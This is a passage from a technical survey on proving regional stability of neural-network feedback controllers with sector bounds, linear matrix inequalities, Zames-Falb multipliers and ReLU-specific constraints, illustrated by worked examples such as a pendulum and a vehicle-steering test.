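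Each neuron now satisfies (wᵢ − αᵢvᵢ)(vᵢ − wᵢ) ≥ 0 within its range. In the LMI, the top left block changes from A'PA − P to

A'PA − P − 2D'Λ diag(α) D

where diag(α) is the diagonal matrix of the lower limits. The extra term can make the block negative definite even if A has eigenvalues above 1 in magnitude.

### Keeping the ellipsoid inside the box

The candidate region is the ellipsoid x'Px ≤ 1. It has to lie inside every slab. The largest value of Wᵢx on the ellipsoid is √(WᵢP⁻¹Wᵢ'), so the condition is WᵢP⁻¹Wᵢ' ≤ rᵢ². This contains the inverse of P and so is not linear in P, but it is equivalent to

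[rᵢ², Wᵢ; Wᵢ', P] ≥ 0

which is an LMI. There is one such condition for each first-layer neuron. The other layers need none, because their ranges follow from those of the first layer.

Among all solutions, Yin and colleagues choose the one with the smallest trace of P. The trace is the sum of the inverse squares of the ellipsoid's half-lengths, so minimizing it mainly lengthens the short axes. The ellipsoid with the smallest trace may not have the largest volume. An ellipse with half-lengths 0.7 and 10 has seven times the area of the unit circle, but its trace is 2.05 and the circle's is 2, so the SDP would return the circle. Measuring the pendulum's angle in degrees instead of radians can also change which ellipse has the smallest trace. *Regional stability conditions for recurrent neural network-based control systems* (La Bella, Farina and colleagues, 2024) instead lets the designer maximize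 either the ellipsoid's volume or the radius of the largest ball inside it. Maximizing the volume removes the dependence on units.

### Why the argument is not circular

The local sectors hold only if the state stays in a certain region, and the proof that it stays there uses the local sectors. Induction over time steps resolves this. Suppose x(k) lies in the ellipsoid. Then every first-layer input is in its range, so every later input is too, and all the local sectors hold at step k. The LMI now gives

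V(x(k+1)) ≤ V(x(k)) − ε|x(k)|²

for some ε > 0, so x(k+1) also lies in the ellipsoid, and the same reasoning applies to the next step. The sectors at step k depend only on x(k), so the argument assumes nothing about later states. If the starting state is in the ellipsoid, the whole trajectory remains there and V falls at every step. The ellipsoid is therefore an invariant set inside the region of attraction.

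V decreases at every step that starts in the box, but a step that starts outside the ellipsoid may leave the box, and the sectors no longer hold there. The decrease in V therefore doesn't certify the whole box. For example, the earlier loop a⁺ = 0.9a + 10b, b⁺ = 0.9b has a quadratic V that decreases everywhere, yet from a = 0, b = 1 it leaves the range |a| ≤ 5 in one step.

### An unstable plant with one neuron

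The loop x⁺ = 1.2x − tanh(x) has an unstable plant and a bounded control action, so its region of attraction is limited. Its fixed points satisfy 0.2x = tanh(x) and lie at x = 0 and about ±5.0. Trajectories that start between the outer two points converge to zero, and those that start beyond them diverge, so the true region of attraction is |x| < 5.0.

Here the first-layer input is x itself, and the box is the interval from −r to r. With P = 1, the LMI is

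[0.44 − 2αλ, (1 + α)λ − 1.2; (1 + α)λ − 1.2, 1 − 2λ] < 0

For r = 2, α is 0.482, and λ = 0.8 gives the matrix [−0.331, −0.014; −0.014, −0.6], which is negative definite. The ellipsoid must also fit in the box, which requires P ≥ 1/r² = 0.25. Dividing both P and λ by 4 keeps the matrix negative definite and gives P = 0.25, so the certified region is the whole interval from −2 to 2.

A single step multiplies the state by 1.2 − tanh(x)/x, which the local sector bounds by 1.2 − α. This bound is 0.72 at r = 2 and 0.95 at r = 4, but 1.03 at r = 6, where the test fails because the bound exceeds 1. The bound reaches 1 when α = 0.2, or tanh(r) = 0.2r, which is also the equation for the edge of the true region, at r of about 5.0. The test can therefore certify any interval with a smaller r.

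The analysis adds no conservatism here because the loop reaches the sector's worst gain at x = ±r. With one state, the ellipsoid, the box and the true region are also intervals centred on zero, so they can coincide.

### What several neurons lose

Pauli, Gramlich and colleagues (2021), in *Linear systems with neural network nonlinearities*, write the sector condition as wᵢ = δᵢvᵢ, where each gain δᵢ can take any value between αᵢ and βᵢ. In the real network, a single state determines all the gains, but the constraints allow each one to vary independently.

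The certified interval shrinks if −tanh(x) is rewritten as tanh(x) − 2 tanh(x), computed by two neurons. The loop is unchanged, but the LMI must now cover the case where the first neuron has gain 1 and the second has gain α, which makes the worst gain 1.2 + 1 − 2α. This is below 1 only if α > 0.6, so the certified bound on r falls from 5.0 to 1.51.

With several states, the ellipsoid's shape causes a further loss. An ellipsoid inside a box cannot fill the corners, and the region of attraction may have a long, curved shape that an ellipsoid cannot match.

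### Choosing the box

The ellipsoid has to fit inside the box. Enlarging the box leaves more room for the ellipsoid but widens the sectors, so fewer matrices P satisfy the LMI. Near the largest box for which the LMI has a solution, the few ellipsoids left may have shapes that fit the box badly, and the certified region can be smaller than with a smaller box. This does not happen in the one-neuron example, where the ellipsoid is an interval and has only one possible shape.

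Making the box another unknown of the SDP would make the problem nonconvex, because each αᵢ depends nonlinearly on the half-widths and multiplies the unknown λᵢ. Yin and colleagues therefore give every first-layer neuron the same half-width δ, solve the SDP for a grid of δ values and keep the best result.

Pauli and colleagues search for δ more systematically. They first use *bisection* to find the largest δ for which the SDP has a solution. They test the midpoint of an interval, keep the half that contains the limit and repeat. This works because a loop that passes with one box also passes with any smaller box, whose sectors are narrower. They then use *golden-section search* to find the δ with the smallest trace. This method compares the trace at two interior points and discards the end of the interval next to the worse one. Each round reuses one of the two points, so it needs only one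 new SDP. It also shortens the interval to 62 per cent of its length, so ten rounds narrow it by a factor of more than 100. For a car-steering controller that Yin and colleagues had analysed with δ = 0.6, the search reduced the trace from 4.4 to 3.8 using only sector constraints.

Golden-section search can miss the best δ if the trace has several local minima. The certified region is then smaller than it could be, but every solution the search finds is still a valid certificate.

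Sharing one half-width across neurons is also restrictive. The neurons with the largest weights have the narrowest slabs, so they may limit the ellipsoid while other neurons use only part of their range. Separate half-widths could help, but with 32 first-layer neurons the search would have 32 dimensions instead of one.

For tanh networks without biases, the local test succeeds for some box whenever the linearized loop is exponentially stable, though the certified region may be very small. As the box shrinks, every α approaches 1 and the sectors narrow to the line w = v, so the LMI turns into the stability test for the linearized loop. A tanh controller that balances the pendulum near upright can therefore pass the local test, although no such controller can pass the global one.

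### Equilibria away from zero

With biases, or at a setpoint other than zero, a neuron's input at the equilibrium is some value v\*, and the sector has to be centred on the point (v\*, tanh(v\*)). Yin and colleagues call this an *offset local sector*. If the input stays between v̲ and v̄, the lower limit is the smaller of the slopes of the lines from the centre to the two ends of the graph:

α = min{ (tanh(v̄) − tanh(v\*))/(v̄ − v\*), (tanh(v\*) − tanh(v̲))/(v\* − v̲) }

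The upper limit β = 1 is always valid, but a smaller one may also hold. For v\* = 1 and inputs between 0 and 2, the two slopes are 0.20 and 0.76. The curve bends in only one direction over this range, so these are also the extreme slopes, and the sector is [0.20, 0.76]. A range of the same width centred on zero gives [0.76, 1]. The first sector has lower limits because neurons that are already partly saturated at the equilibrium respond less to a change in the state.

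For ReLU, the result depends on whether the range contains the kink at zero. If it does not, the neuron is linear over that range, with slope 0 or 1, and the sector shrinks to a single line. For v\* = 1 and inputs between −1 and 3, Pauli and colleagues' formula gives the sector [0.5, 1], and for v\* = −1 and inputs between −3 and 1 it gives [0, 0.5]. If v\* = 0, the sector is [0, 1] however small the box. The local test therefore cannot certify an unstable plant with a bias-free ReLU controller, and certifying such loops requires other constraints.

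The offset also limits which constraints sharper tests can use. Pauli and colleagues point out that neurons with different values of v\* have different shifted activation functions, so constraints that require all neurons to share one function no longer apply.

### Letting the optimization choose the range

For a saturating function, the SDP can choose the range itself. Let ψ(v) = v − sat(v) be the part of v that the function sat cuts off beyond ±1, known as the *deadzone* function. For any number ω with |v − ω| ≤ 1,

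ψ(v)(ψ(v) − ω) ≤ 0

so ψ(v) lies between 0 and ω. If v > 1, for example, ψ(v) = v − 1, which is positive and at most ω. Control engineers call this a *generalized sector condition*. They usually make ω a linear function of the state and treat its coefficients as unknowns. For linear feedback through a saturating motor, a change of variables then turns the whole problem into LMIs, with no outer search.

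For example, the loop x⁺ = 1.2x − sat(x) can be written as x⁺ = 0.2x + ψ(x). If ω = gx, with g between 0 and 1, the condition holds while |x| ≤ 1/(1 − g). The worst-case gain is 0.2 + g, which must be below 1, so g can be any number below 0.8. As g approaches 0.8, the certified interval approaches |x| < 5, which is again the true region of attraction.

Frank, Shakib and Staab use such conditions to train recurrent networks, which have an internal state, as models of unknown systems. According to *Guaranteeing Stability and Generalization in Neural Network Models for Dynamical Systems* (University of Stuttgart, 2026), each model comes with a certificate that a particular set of states is invariant. In numerical tests, the method identified systems that methods requiring global stability could not.

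### Networks that imitate model predictive control

Regional certificates matter for networks that replace *model predictive control* (MPC). At every step, an MPC controller computes the sequence of future actions that minimizes an objective function, subject to limits on the states and actions, and applies only the first action. This can be too slow for a fast system, so engineers train a network to imitate the controller from examples. A stability proof for the original controller does not automatically cover the network, because even small imitation errors can affect the loop's stability.

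Some papers bound those errors. Fabiani and Goulart (2021), in *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers*, give stability conditions based on the largest error and the error's Lipschitz constant. Li and You (2026), in *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control*, bound the width and depth that a ReLU network needs to approximate MPC with guarantees for the closed loop. Like the small-gain test, these bounds do not account for the sign of the error, so a network can fail the conditions and still stabilize the plant.

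The alternative is to analyse the network directly. A linear plant with a ReLU controller is *piecewise affine*, meaning that the state space divides into pieces, each with its own affine update rule. *Análise de estabilidade de sistemas lineares controlados por redes neurais emulando MPC* (Zanette, Cabral and colleagues, 2023) derives LMIs from this structure and allows for motor limits that differ in the two directions. In 2026 the same researchers extended the work to regional stability.

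For some plants only a regional result is possible. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) gives a two-state example in which any trajectory that starts with |x₂| ≥ 2 keeps |x₂| ≥ 2 under every controller. The example uses a neural network controller with two hidden layers of five ReLU neurons, trained on 62,500 samples of an MPC controller. Two more neurons keep its output between −1 and 1. The paper estimates the closed loop's region of attraction using polynomial inequalities.

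### Learning a model together with its region

Harting, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction*, note that existing region estimates are generally conservative and that the LMIs become expensive for large networks. They avoid both problems by building the region into a model as it learns. The model is a *neural ODE*, a differential equation dx/dt = f(x) whose right-hand side is a neural network. A second network represents a Lyapunov function V, and a final layer corrects f along the gradient of V so that

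∇V(x)'f(x) = −(1 − V(x)²)φ(x)

for some function φ that is positive away from the equilibrium. This is a version of an equation that Vladimir Zubov introduced to describe regions of attraction exactly. If V also approaches 1 at the edge of the set where V < 1, that set is the whole region of attraction.

For example, solutions of dx/dt = −x + x³ converge to zero exactly when they start in the interval |x| < 1. The function V = x² satisfies the equation with φ = 2x²/(1 + x²), and V < 1 gives the same interval.

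Harting and colleagues prove that their models can approximate any sufficiently smooth system with an exponentially stable equilibrium throughout its region of attraction. The region is exact for the learned model, but for the physical system that produced the data it is only as accurate as the model.

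## Using slope and memory: Zames-Falb multipliers

A sector constraint applies to one neuron at one moment. Suppose a neuron's input v is 1 and its output w is 0.2, and one step later v is 0.9 and w is 0.8. Both pairs satisfy w(v − w) ≥ 0, but tanh cannot produce them, because the output rises while the input falls. The sector constraint does not use the facts that the activation function is the same at every time step and that its slope is never negative. Zames-Falb multipliers use both facts by linking inputs and outputs at different times.

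### Pairing a signal with a delayed copy

Let f be a nondecreasing function with f(0) = 0, and let w(k) = f(v(k)). Larger inputs give larger outputs, so the lists v(0), …, v(T) and w(0), …, w(T) are in the same order. For two such lists, multiplying matching entries and adding up the products gives the largest sum that any pairing can give. Pairing v with a delayed copy of w therefore cannot give more:

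Σ v(k)w(k) ≥ Σ v(k)w(k−1)

Both sums run from k = 0 to T, and w(−1) = 0. The delayed list gains a zero and loses its last entry, so it is not strictly a reordering of w. Adding a zero to the end of both original lists fixes this, and they stay in the same order because f(0) = 0.

For example, suppose f clips its input to the range [−2, 2]. The inputs 1, 2, 3 then give outputs 1, 2, 2, and the products of inputs and outputs sum to 11. If the outputs are delayed by one step to 0, 1, 2, the sum is only 8. The outputs 1, 0, 0 satisfy the sector constraint for the same inputs but fail this test, because the sum is 1 and the delayed sum is 2.

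The upper limit on the slope enters through the difference s = v − w, the amount by which the output falls short of the input. If the slopes of f lie between 0 and 1, s is also a nondecreasing function of v. So w and s are in the same order, and

Σ w(k)(s(k) − s(k−1)) ≥ 0

This is the *off-by-one* constraint, which Yin and colleagues add to their sector constraints. If the slopes lie between narrower limits μ and ν, the same argument works with w − μv in place of w and νv − w in place of s. For tanh with inputs between −r and r, μ = 1 − tanh²(r) and ν = 1.

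### From one delay to many

Stacking the values of w and s into vectors turns the off-by-one constraint into w'Ms ≥ 0. For three time steps,

M = [1, 0, 0; −1, 1, 0; 0, −1, 1]

Every *doubly hyperdominant* matrix M also gives w'Ms ≥ 0. A matrix is doubly hyperdominant if its off-diagonal entries are zero or negative and its row and column sums are all zero or positive. To see why the inequality holds, let m be the largest diagonal entry of M and write M = m(I − H). The entries of H are nonnegative, and its rows and columns each sum to at most 1. Any such matrix is a weighted average of pairings that match each entry of w with at most one entry of s, and vice versa. No pairing gives a larger sum than w's, so w'Hs ≤ w's and therefore w'Ms ≥ 0.

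A practical test uses the same weights at every time step. With weights mⱼ for delays j from −N to N, the constraint is

Σₖ Σⱼ mⱼ w(k)s(k−j) ≥ 0, where mⱼ ≤ 0 for j ≠ 0 and Σⱼ mⱼ ≥ 0

A set of weights that meets these conditions is a *Zames-Falb multiplier*. The off-by-one constraint has m₀ = 1 and m₁ = −1. A *causal* multiplier uses only delays j ≥ 0, which pair the current output with current and earlier values of s. An *acausal* multiplier also has weights for j < 0, which pair an output with later values of s. A filter can compute these products without prediction by storing w(k) and forming w(k)s(k+1) one step later. *Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) writes out this rearrangement and shows that the sum is nonnegative after any number of steps.

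If f is odd, meaning f(−v) = −f(v), as with tanh, the absolute values of w and s are also in the same order. The weights for j ≠ 0 can then have either sign, as long as their absolute values sum to at most m₀.

### Integral quadratic constraints

The Zames-Falb constraint is an example of an *integral quadratic constraint* (IQC). An IQC has two parts, a stable linear filter and a symmetric matrix M. The filter starts at zero, takes v and w as inputs, and produces an output r(k) that can contain past values of both. The constraint is

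r(0)'Mr(0) + r(1)'Mr(1) + … + r(T)'Mr(T) ≥ 0

The sector constraint is the special case with no memory, where every term is nonnegative on its own. With memory, individual terms can be negative. If f again clips its input at ±2, the inputs 3 and then 1 give w = 2 and then 1, and s = 1 and then 0. The off-by-one terms are then 2 and −1, with running totals of 2 and 1.

An IQC is *hard* if the running total is nonnegative for every T. It is *soft* if only the infinite sum must be nonnegative, for signals with finite energy. For example, the terms −1, 2, 0, 0, … satisfy a soft IQC but not a hard one. Megretski and Rantzer's original framework uses soft IQCs, usually written as integrals over frequency, to prove a finite L2 gain.

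A regional proof needs hard IQCs because the Lyapunov function V may rise at any step where the IQC term is negative. Summing over steps 0 to T shows only that V at step T+1 is at most its starting value minus the running total of the IQC terms. A hard IQC keeps that total nonnegative at every step, so V never exceeds its starting value and the neurons' inputs stay inside the box where the local bounds hold. With a soft IQC, the total could be negative for some steps, and V could rise enough for the inputs to leave the box and invalidate the bounds before the total recovered. A soft IQC also assumes that the signals have finite energy, which the proof has yet to establish.

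### The larger matrix inequality

The filter's memory becomes part of the state. For the off-by-one constraint, each neuron needs one stored number, the previous value of s. Let ψ collect these numbers. In the notation of the basic test, with v = Dx + Ew, the enlarged system is

x⁺ = Ax + BCw

ψ⁺ = Dx + (E − I)w

The Lyapunov function is now V = ξ'Pξ, where ξ stacks x and ψ. The LMI requires

V(ξ⁺) − V(ξ) + (sector terms) + 2 Σ ηᵢwᵢ(sᵢ − ψᵢ) < 0

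for all nonzero ξ and w, with one new weight ηᵢ ≥ 0 per neuron. The unknowns P, λ and η still enter linearly. For a two-state plant with 64 neurons, the matrix grows from 66 rows to 130, and the number of unknowns from 67 to 2,339. Of these, 2,211 are entries of P.

Since the filter starts at zero, the certified region is the set of plant states x with x'Pₓx ≤ 1, where Pₓ is the top left block of P. Every trajectory that starts in this ellipsoid converges. In the test without memory, the certified ellipsoid was also invariant, but here it may not be. Once the filter state ψ is nonzero, a trajectory can leave the ellipsoid for a while, although it remains inside the box.

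### What one delay can prove

In the loop y⁺ = 1.8y − 0.81y⁻ − S sat(y), sector constraints certify stability only for S below about 0.08. A Zames-Falb multiplier with a single delay raises this limit to about 1.30.

The calculation is easiest one frequency at a time. On a sinusoid of frequency ω, a delay of one step is multiplication by 1/z, where z = e^{iω}. The loop gives v = −S·G(z)w with G(z) = 1/(z − 1.8 + 0.81/z), and so s = −(1 + S·G(z))w. The multiplier becomes M(z) = Σ mⱼz⁻ʲ, and the Zames-Falb constraint contradicts the loop equation if

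Re{M(z)(1 + S·G(z))} > 0 at every frequency

Then no nonzero signal of finite energy can satisfy both. Carrasco, Heath and colleagues (2018) state the resulting theorem in *Convex searches for discrete-time Zames-Falb multipliers*. It certifies stability for every function within the slope limits.

With M(z) = 1 − 1/z and c = cos ω, the real part equals

(1 − c)·[1 + S(2c − 1.61)/(3.24c² − 6.516c + 3.2761)]

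The square bracket is positive at every frequency when S < 1.299. At ω = 0 the factor 1 − c is zero, but using 1 − h/z with h slightly below 1 makes the real part positive there too. The sector test, which corresponds to M = 1, fails at low frequencies because the plant's response lags so far behind its input that the real part of 1 + S·G(z) is negative even for small S. The factor 1 − 1/z shifts the phase forward by almost a quarter turn at those frequencies.

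### Neurons that share one function

In a network without biases, all tanh neurons apply the same function, so the rearrangement argument works across neurons as well as across time. It can pair the output of one neuron with the s of another. Each weight mⱼ becomes a matrix Mⱼ with a row and a column for every neuron. Pauli and colleagues distinguish three versions of these matrices. Diagonal matrices link each neuron only to its own past, block-diagonal matrices also link neurons in the same layer, and full matrices link all neurons.

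Such links help even without any delay. Rewriting −tanh(x) as tanh(x) − 2 tanh(x) in the loop x⁺ = 1.2x − tanh(x) reduced the certified bound on |x| from 5.0 to 1.51, because the test let the two neurons respond differently to the same input. The slope restriction between the two neurons is

(w₁ − w₂)((v₁ − v₂) − (w₁ − w₂)) ≥ 0

Here v₁ = v₂, so this reads −(w₁ − w₂)² ≥ 0, which forces w₁ = w₂. The certified bound returns to 5.0.

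Biases remove this advantage, because neurons with different equilibrium inputs v\* have different shifted functions. If v\* is 0 for one neuron and 2 for another, a deviation of 0.5 changes the first output by 0.46, while a deviation of 1 changes the second by only 0.03. Since the larger deviation produces the smaller change, a constraint linking the two neurons would be false. The coupled version of LipSDP failed for the same reason. A nonzero setpoint has the same effect even in a network without biases. The diagonal version remains valid because each neuron's shifted function doesn't change over time. However, that function is generally not odd, so we also lose the extra freedom in the signs of the weights.

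Pauli and colleagues tested the three versions on a linearized pendulum. They trained a tanh network with two layers of five neurons and no biases to imitate a model predictive controller whose torque was limited to ±1 newton-metre. With one delay in each direction, the diagonal multipliers hardly enlarged the certified region compared with sector constraints alone, but the block-diagonal and full versions clearly did. For this controller, almost all the benefit came from using the fact that the neurons share the same activation function.

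### Full-block multipliers

The usual sector constraints give each neuron a separate weight. A *full-block* multiplier drops this restriction. It writes the activations as w = Δv, where Δ is a diagonal matrix of gains between α and β, and accepts any symmetric matrix Π for which

[I; Δ]'Π[I; Δ] ≥ 0 for every allowed Δ

Π can contain products of different neurons' inputs and outputs. It doesn't require the neurons to share a function, so it remains valid with biases. Pauli and colleagues also describe a version with one step of memory, based on a criterion of Vladimir Yakubovich. This version adds the relation w(k) − w(k−1) = Δ(v(k) − v(k−1)), where the gains now lie between the slope limits.

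The condition is hard to check because it must hold for infinitely many matrices Δ. If the diagonal entries of the lower right block of Π are zero or negative, it is enough to check the combinations in which every gain is at one of its limits. The number of these combinations doubles with each neuron, from 1,024 for ten neurons to about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for 64. Pauli and colleagues leave more scalable approximations to future work.

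### The vehicle-steering test

Yin and colleagues measured how much memory helps, using the example of a car travelling at 28 metres per second. The plant has four states: the distance to the lane edge, the heading error, and the rates of change of both. The controller is a tanh network with two layers of 32 neurons, which they trained by policy gradient, a form of reinforcement learning. It sets the steering angle, which saturates at 30 degrees. The analysis assumes a straight road and adds an unknown linear error at the actuator with a gain of at most 10 per cent.

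With the half-width of the box fixed at δ = 0.6, adding the off-by-one constraint reduced the trace of Pₓ from 4.4 to 2.9 and raised the determinant of Pₓ⁻¹ from 3.2 × 10⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁶. An ellipsoid's volume is proportional to the square root of this determinant, so the volume of the certified region grew by about 85 per cent. The largest δ for which the SDP had a solution rose from 0.67 to 1.4, because the slope information compensated for the wider sectors.

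Pauli and colleagues repeated the test with diagonal multipliers, using their search for the best δ. They timed the SDP on an ordinary laptop.

| Constraints | Trace of Pₓ | Largest δ | Unknowns | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sector only | 3.842 | 0.67 | 98 | 0.88 s |
| Sector and causal, one delay (off-by-one) | 2.726 | 1.47 | 2,754 | 124 s |
| Sector and acausal, one delay each way | 2.696 | 1.51 | 9,442 | 2,095 s |

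The causal multiplier reduced the trace by 29 per cent and took about 140 times as long. The acausal multiplier reduced it by a further 1 per cent and took 17 times as long as the causal one. Most of the extra unknowns are in P, which has at least 68 rows and 2,346 free entries with one stored number per neuron, and at least 132 rows and 8,778 free entries with two. Ten rounds of the search for δ would take almost six hours with the acausal multiplier.

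### Choosing a multiplier

The amount of computation depends on the number of weights and on the number of filter states, which enlarge P. The table below gives only the number of weights for n neurons, from Pauli and colleagues' formulas. The last column is for two layers of 32 neurons, and the Zames-Falb rows assume one delay in each direction.

| Class | Condition | Weights | For 64 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
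| Diagonal sector | none | n | 64 |
| Full-block sector | none | n(2n + 1) | 8,256 |
| Full-block sector and slope | none | 2n(4n + 1) | 32,896 |
| Zames-Falb, diagonal | none | 3n | 192 |
| Zames-Falb, within layers | same function in each layer | 3 Σ nᵢ² | 6,144 |
| Zames-Falb, all neurons | same function throughout | 3n² | 12,288 |

The diagonal sector test takes about a second for a network of this size, so it makes sense to run it first and stop if the region is large enough. If the region is too small, and the network has no biases and its equilibrium is at zero, the next option is to link neurons without delay. This needs up to n² weights but no filter states, so P keeps its original size. With biases, the next option is the off-by-one constraint. The vehicle test suggests trying it before acausal multipliers, although one controller is weak evidence for a general rule. Full-block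 multipliers are practical only for networks with perhaps a dozen neurons.

Longer filters help some plants much more than others. In one example with a single nonlinearity, Vahedi Noori and colleagues increased the filter's horizon in steps and found certified gains of 0.650, 0.909, 0.911 and 0.911. A linear gain above 1.087 destabilizes this loop, so there was little room for improvement after the second step. For a plant Kharitenko studied, the certified slope rose from 0.28 with a window of two time steps to 1.70 with four and 1.83 with six. Both loops have only one nonlinearity, so an extra delay adds little computation. But with 64 neurons and four plant states, two delays in each direction would give P about 260 rows and 34,000 unknowns.

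In theory, a longer filter never gives a worse result, because the extra weights can be set to zero. In *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU*, Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove this for bounds on the L2 gain and extend the multipliers to use the particular shape of ReLU.

### How much these multipliers can prove

In discrete time, the conditions on the weights are necessary as well as sufficient. Carrasco and colleagues point out that any linear multiplier outside the class violates the inequality for some monotone function. They also show that a long enough finite filter can replace any multiplier with infinite memory.

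A search may fail only because the filter was too short. *Duality bounds for discrete-time Zames-Falb multipliers* (Zhang, Carrasco and Heath, 2020) gives tests that can prove that no multiplier of any length exists. The simplest test uses a single frequency. At ω = 2π/7, for example, each delay rotates a sinusoid by a multiple of one seventh of a turn. The value of every multiplier at that frequency is then a nonnegative combination of seven complex numbers, 1 and the six values of 1 − e^{−2πik/7}. If none of these seven gives a positive real part, no multiplier does. For the loop y⁺ = 1.8y − 0.81y⁻ − S sat(y), this happens once S exceeds 1.303. The single delay already certified stability up to S = 1.299, so longer filters can add almost nothing unless they use the fact that sat is odd. For odd functions, the same calculation at ω = π/3 gives a limit of 1.358.

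Tests that combine several frequencies are linear programs. In all their examples, Zhang and colleagues found only a small gap between the gains for which a search finds a multiplier and those for which they could rule out every multiplier. They also show that the set of plants with a suitable multiplier is not convex, which probably explains why engineers use these multipliers mainly for analysis and rarely for design.

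If no suitable multiplier exists, the loop might still be stable. But Carrasco and colleagues conjectured that, for one nonlinearity in discrete time, some function within the slope limits then destabilizes the loop. Kharitenko and Scherer (2022), in *On the exactness of a stability test for Lur'e systems*, proved a weaker statement about several copies of the plant, with one slope-restricted map acting on all the copies together. The Zames-Falb test has the same result for any number of copies, and if it fails, there is some number of copies for which no finite bound on the gain holds for all such maps. This left open whether a single copy could be stable when the test fails. *On the Necessity and Sufficiency of Discrete-Time O'Shea-Zames-Falb Multipliers* (2021) had suggested looking for a counterexample that a nonlinear multiplier could certify and a linear one could not.

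In July 2026 Kharitenko disproved the conjecture in a different way. Zames-Falb constraints multiply inputs by outputs, apart from terms that come from the upper slope limit. Kharitenko's test allows every quadratic inequality that holds for two lists in the same order, including inequalities that multiply inputs by inputs. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had found the first sign that this class is larger than the Zames-Falb class, a 4 × 4 matrix for sequences of two time steps. For the plant G(z) = (1.1z + 0.6)/(z² + 1.8z + 0.9), Zames-Falb multipliers certify slopes up to 1.8408. The new test certifies slopes up to 2.1466, and some function with slopes up to 2.1471 destabilizes the loop. To rule out rounding errors, Kharitenko gives an exact certificate in rational numbers for slopes up to 2.

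The new test requires a lot of computation because, with a window of N time steps, it must cover (N + 1)! possible orderings, which is 720 for N = 5. It also handles only one nonlinearity, so it can't yet replace Zames-Falb multipliers for neural controllers.

A failed LMI can sometimes be used to find a function that destabilizes the loop. *Detecting Destabilizing Nonlinearities in Absolute Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Feedback Systems* (Gyotoku, Yuno and colleagues, 2025) studies networks of neurons that share one function, using multipliers without delays. Whenever the paper's LMI has no solution, a companion problem, the *dual* LMI, has one. If the dual solution has rank one and passes a check on signs, it yields a piecewise linear function within the slope limits and a nonzero state at which the loop with that function stays forever. No multiplier could then certify the whole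 class of functions. The loop with the actual activation function, tanh, may still be stable, since tanh is only one member of that class.

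## Tighter constraints for ReLU networks

A test based on slopes has to cover every function within the slope limits, including the zero function. For ReLU neurons, with w = max(0, v), much more is true:

w ≥ 0, w − v ≥ 0, w(w − v) = 0

For an input v, a ReLU outputs w = max(0, v), which is never negative. The difference w − v equals max(0, −v), so it is never negative either, and w and w − v are never both positive. For each v, only w = max(0, v) meets all three conditions.

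The LMI can use w(w − v) = 0 directly because it is quadratic, but it cannot use the linear inequalities w ≥ 0 and w − v ≥ 0. Multiplying nonnegative quantities solves this. For any neurons i and j,

wᵢwⱼ ≥ 0, (wᵢ − vᵢ)(wⱼ − vⱼ) ≥ 0, wᵢ(wⱼ − vⱼ) ≥ 0

The two factors can also come from different time steps. A weighted sum of these products, for all neurons at one time step, is

(w − v)'Q₁(w − v) + w'Q₂w + 2w'Q₃(w − v) ≥ 0

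Q₁ and Q₂ are symmetric matrices with nonnegative entries. Q₃ is a *Metzler* matrix, meaning that its off-diagonal entries are nonnegative. Its diagonal entries can have either sign, because they multiply wᵢ(wᵢ − vᵢ), which is zero. In terms of v and w, the constraint is

[v; w]' [Q₁, −Q₃' − Q₁; −Q₃ − Q₁, Q₁ + Q₂ + Q₃ + Q₃'] [v; w] ≥ 0

The unknown matrices enter this expression linearly, so it can replace the sector terms in the basic LMI. For 64 neurons, these matrices have 8,256 free entries, but the test needs no filter, so P keeps its original size.

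Setting Q₁ = Q₂ = 0 and Q₃ = −M gives the constraint w'M(v − w) ≥ 0 used in the Zames-Falb test. For ReLU, the off-diagonal entries of M must still be zero or negative, but its row and column sums are no longer restricted. ReLU also satisfies max(0, βv) = β max(0, v) for every β ≥ 0. *Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this property adds nothing to the constraints above.

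### An unstable plant with two ReLU neurons

The plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u is unstable on its own. The controller u = −0.7(max(0, x) − max(0, −x)) equals −0.7x, so the loop is x⁺ = 0.5x and converges from every starting state. As with the earlier two-ReLU loop, slope constraints cannot certify its stability, even locally, because they allow both neurons to output zero.

Let w₁ = max(0, x) and w₂ = max(0, −x). The neurons' inputs are x and −x, so the nonnegative quantities are w₁, w₂, w₁ − x and w₂ + x. Expanding both sides confirms that

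−(w₁ − w₂ − x)² = (w₁ − x)(w₂ + x) + w₁w₂ − w₁(w₁ − x) − w₂(w₂ + x)

On the right, the products (w₁ − x)(w₂ + x) and w₁w₂ are nonnegative, while w₁(w₁ − x) and w₂(w₂ + x) are zero, so the right side is at least zero. The left side is at most zero. Both sides must therefore equal zero, which means w₁ − w₂ = x, so the neurons can both output zero only when x = 0.

The LMI uses the same products. Take V = x², give the two nonnegative products weight 1 and the two zero products weight −1.1, and write e for w₁ − w₂ − x. Adding the weighted products to V(x⁺) − V(x) gives

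−0.70x² − 0.70xe − 0.56e² − 0.05(w₁ + w₂)²

This is negative for all nonzero (x, w₁, w₂), so the loop is stable. If the weight were −1 instead of −1.1, the last term would vanish and the expression would be zero whenever x = 0 and w₁ = w₂, violating the strict inequality.

The certificate is global even though the plant is unstable, which is impossible with a tanh controller. In a ReLU loop without biases or motor limits, doubling the starting state doubles the whole trajectory, so if the loop converges from every state near zero, it converges from every state. In *Analysis of Lurie Systems with Magnitude Nonlinearities and Connections to Neural Network Stability Analysis*, Richardson, Turner and Gunn prove a continuous-time version of this result for loops with a unique equilibrium, under mild conditions.

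### Copositive multipliers and stronger classical criteria

At a 2021 conference, Yoshio Ebihara and others brought the signs of ReLU signals into the IQC framework. In *Stability Analysis of Recurrent Neural Networks by IQC with Copositive Mutipliers*, Ebihara, Waki and colleagues (2022) stack w − v and w into one nonnegative vector z and use the constraint z'Qz ≥ 0. Q only needs to be *copositive*, meaning that z'Qz ≥ 0 for every z with no negative entries, whereas a positive semidefinite matrix must satisfy this inequality for every z.

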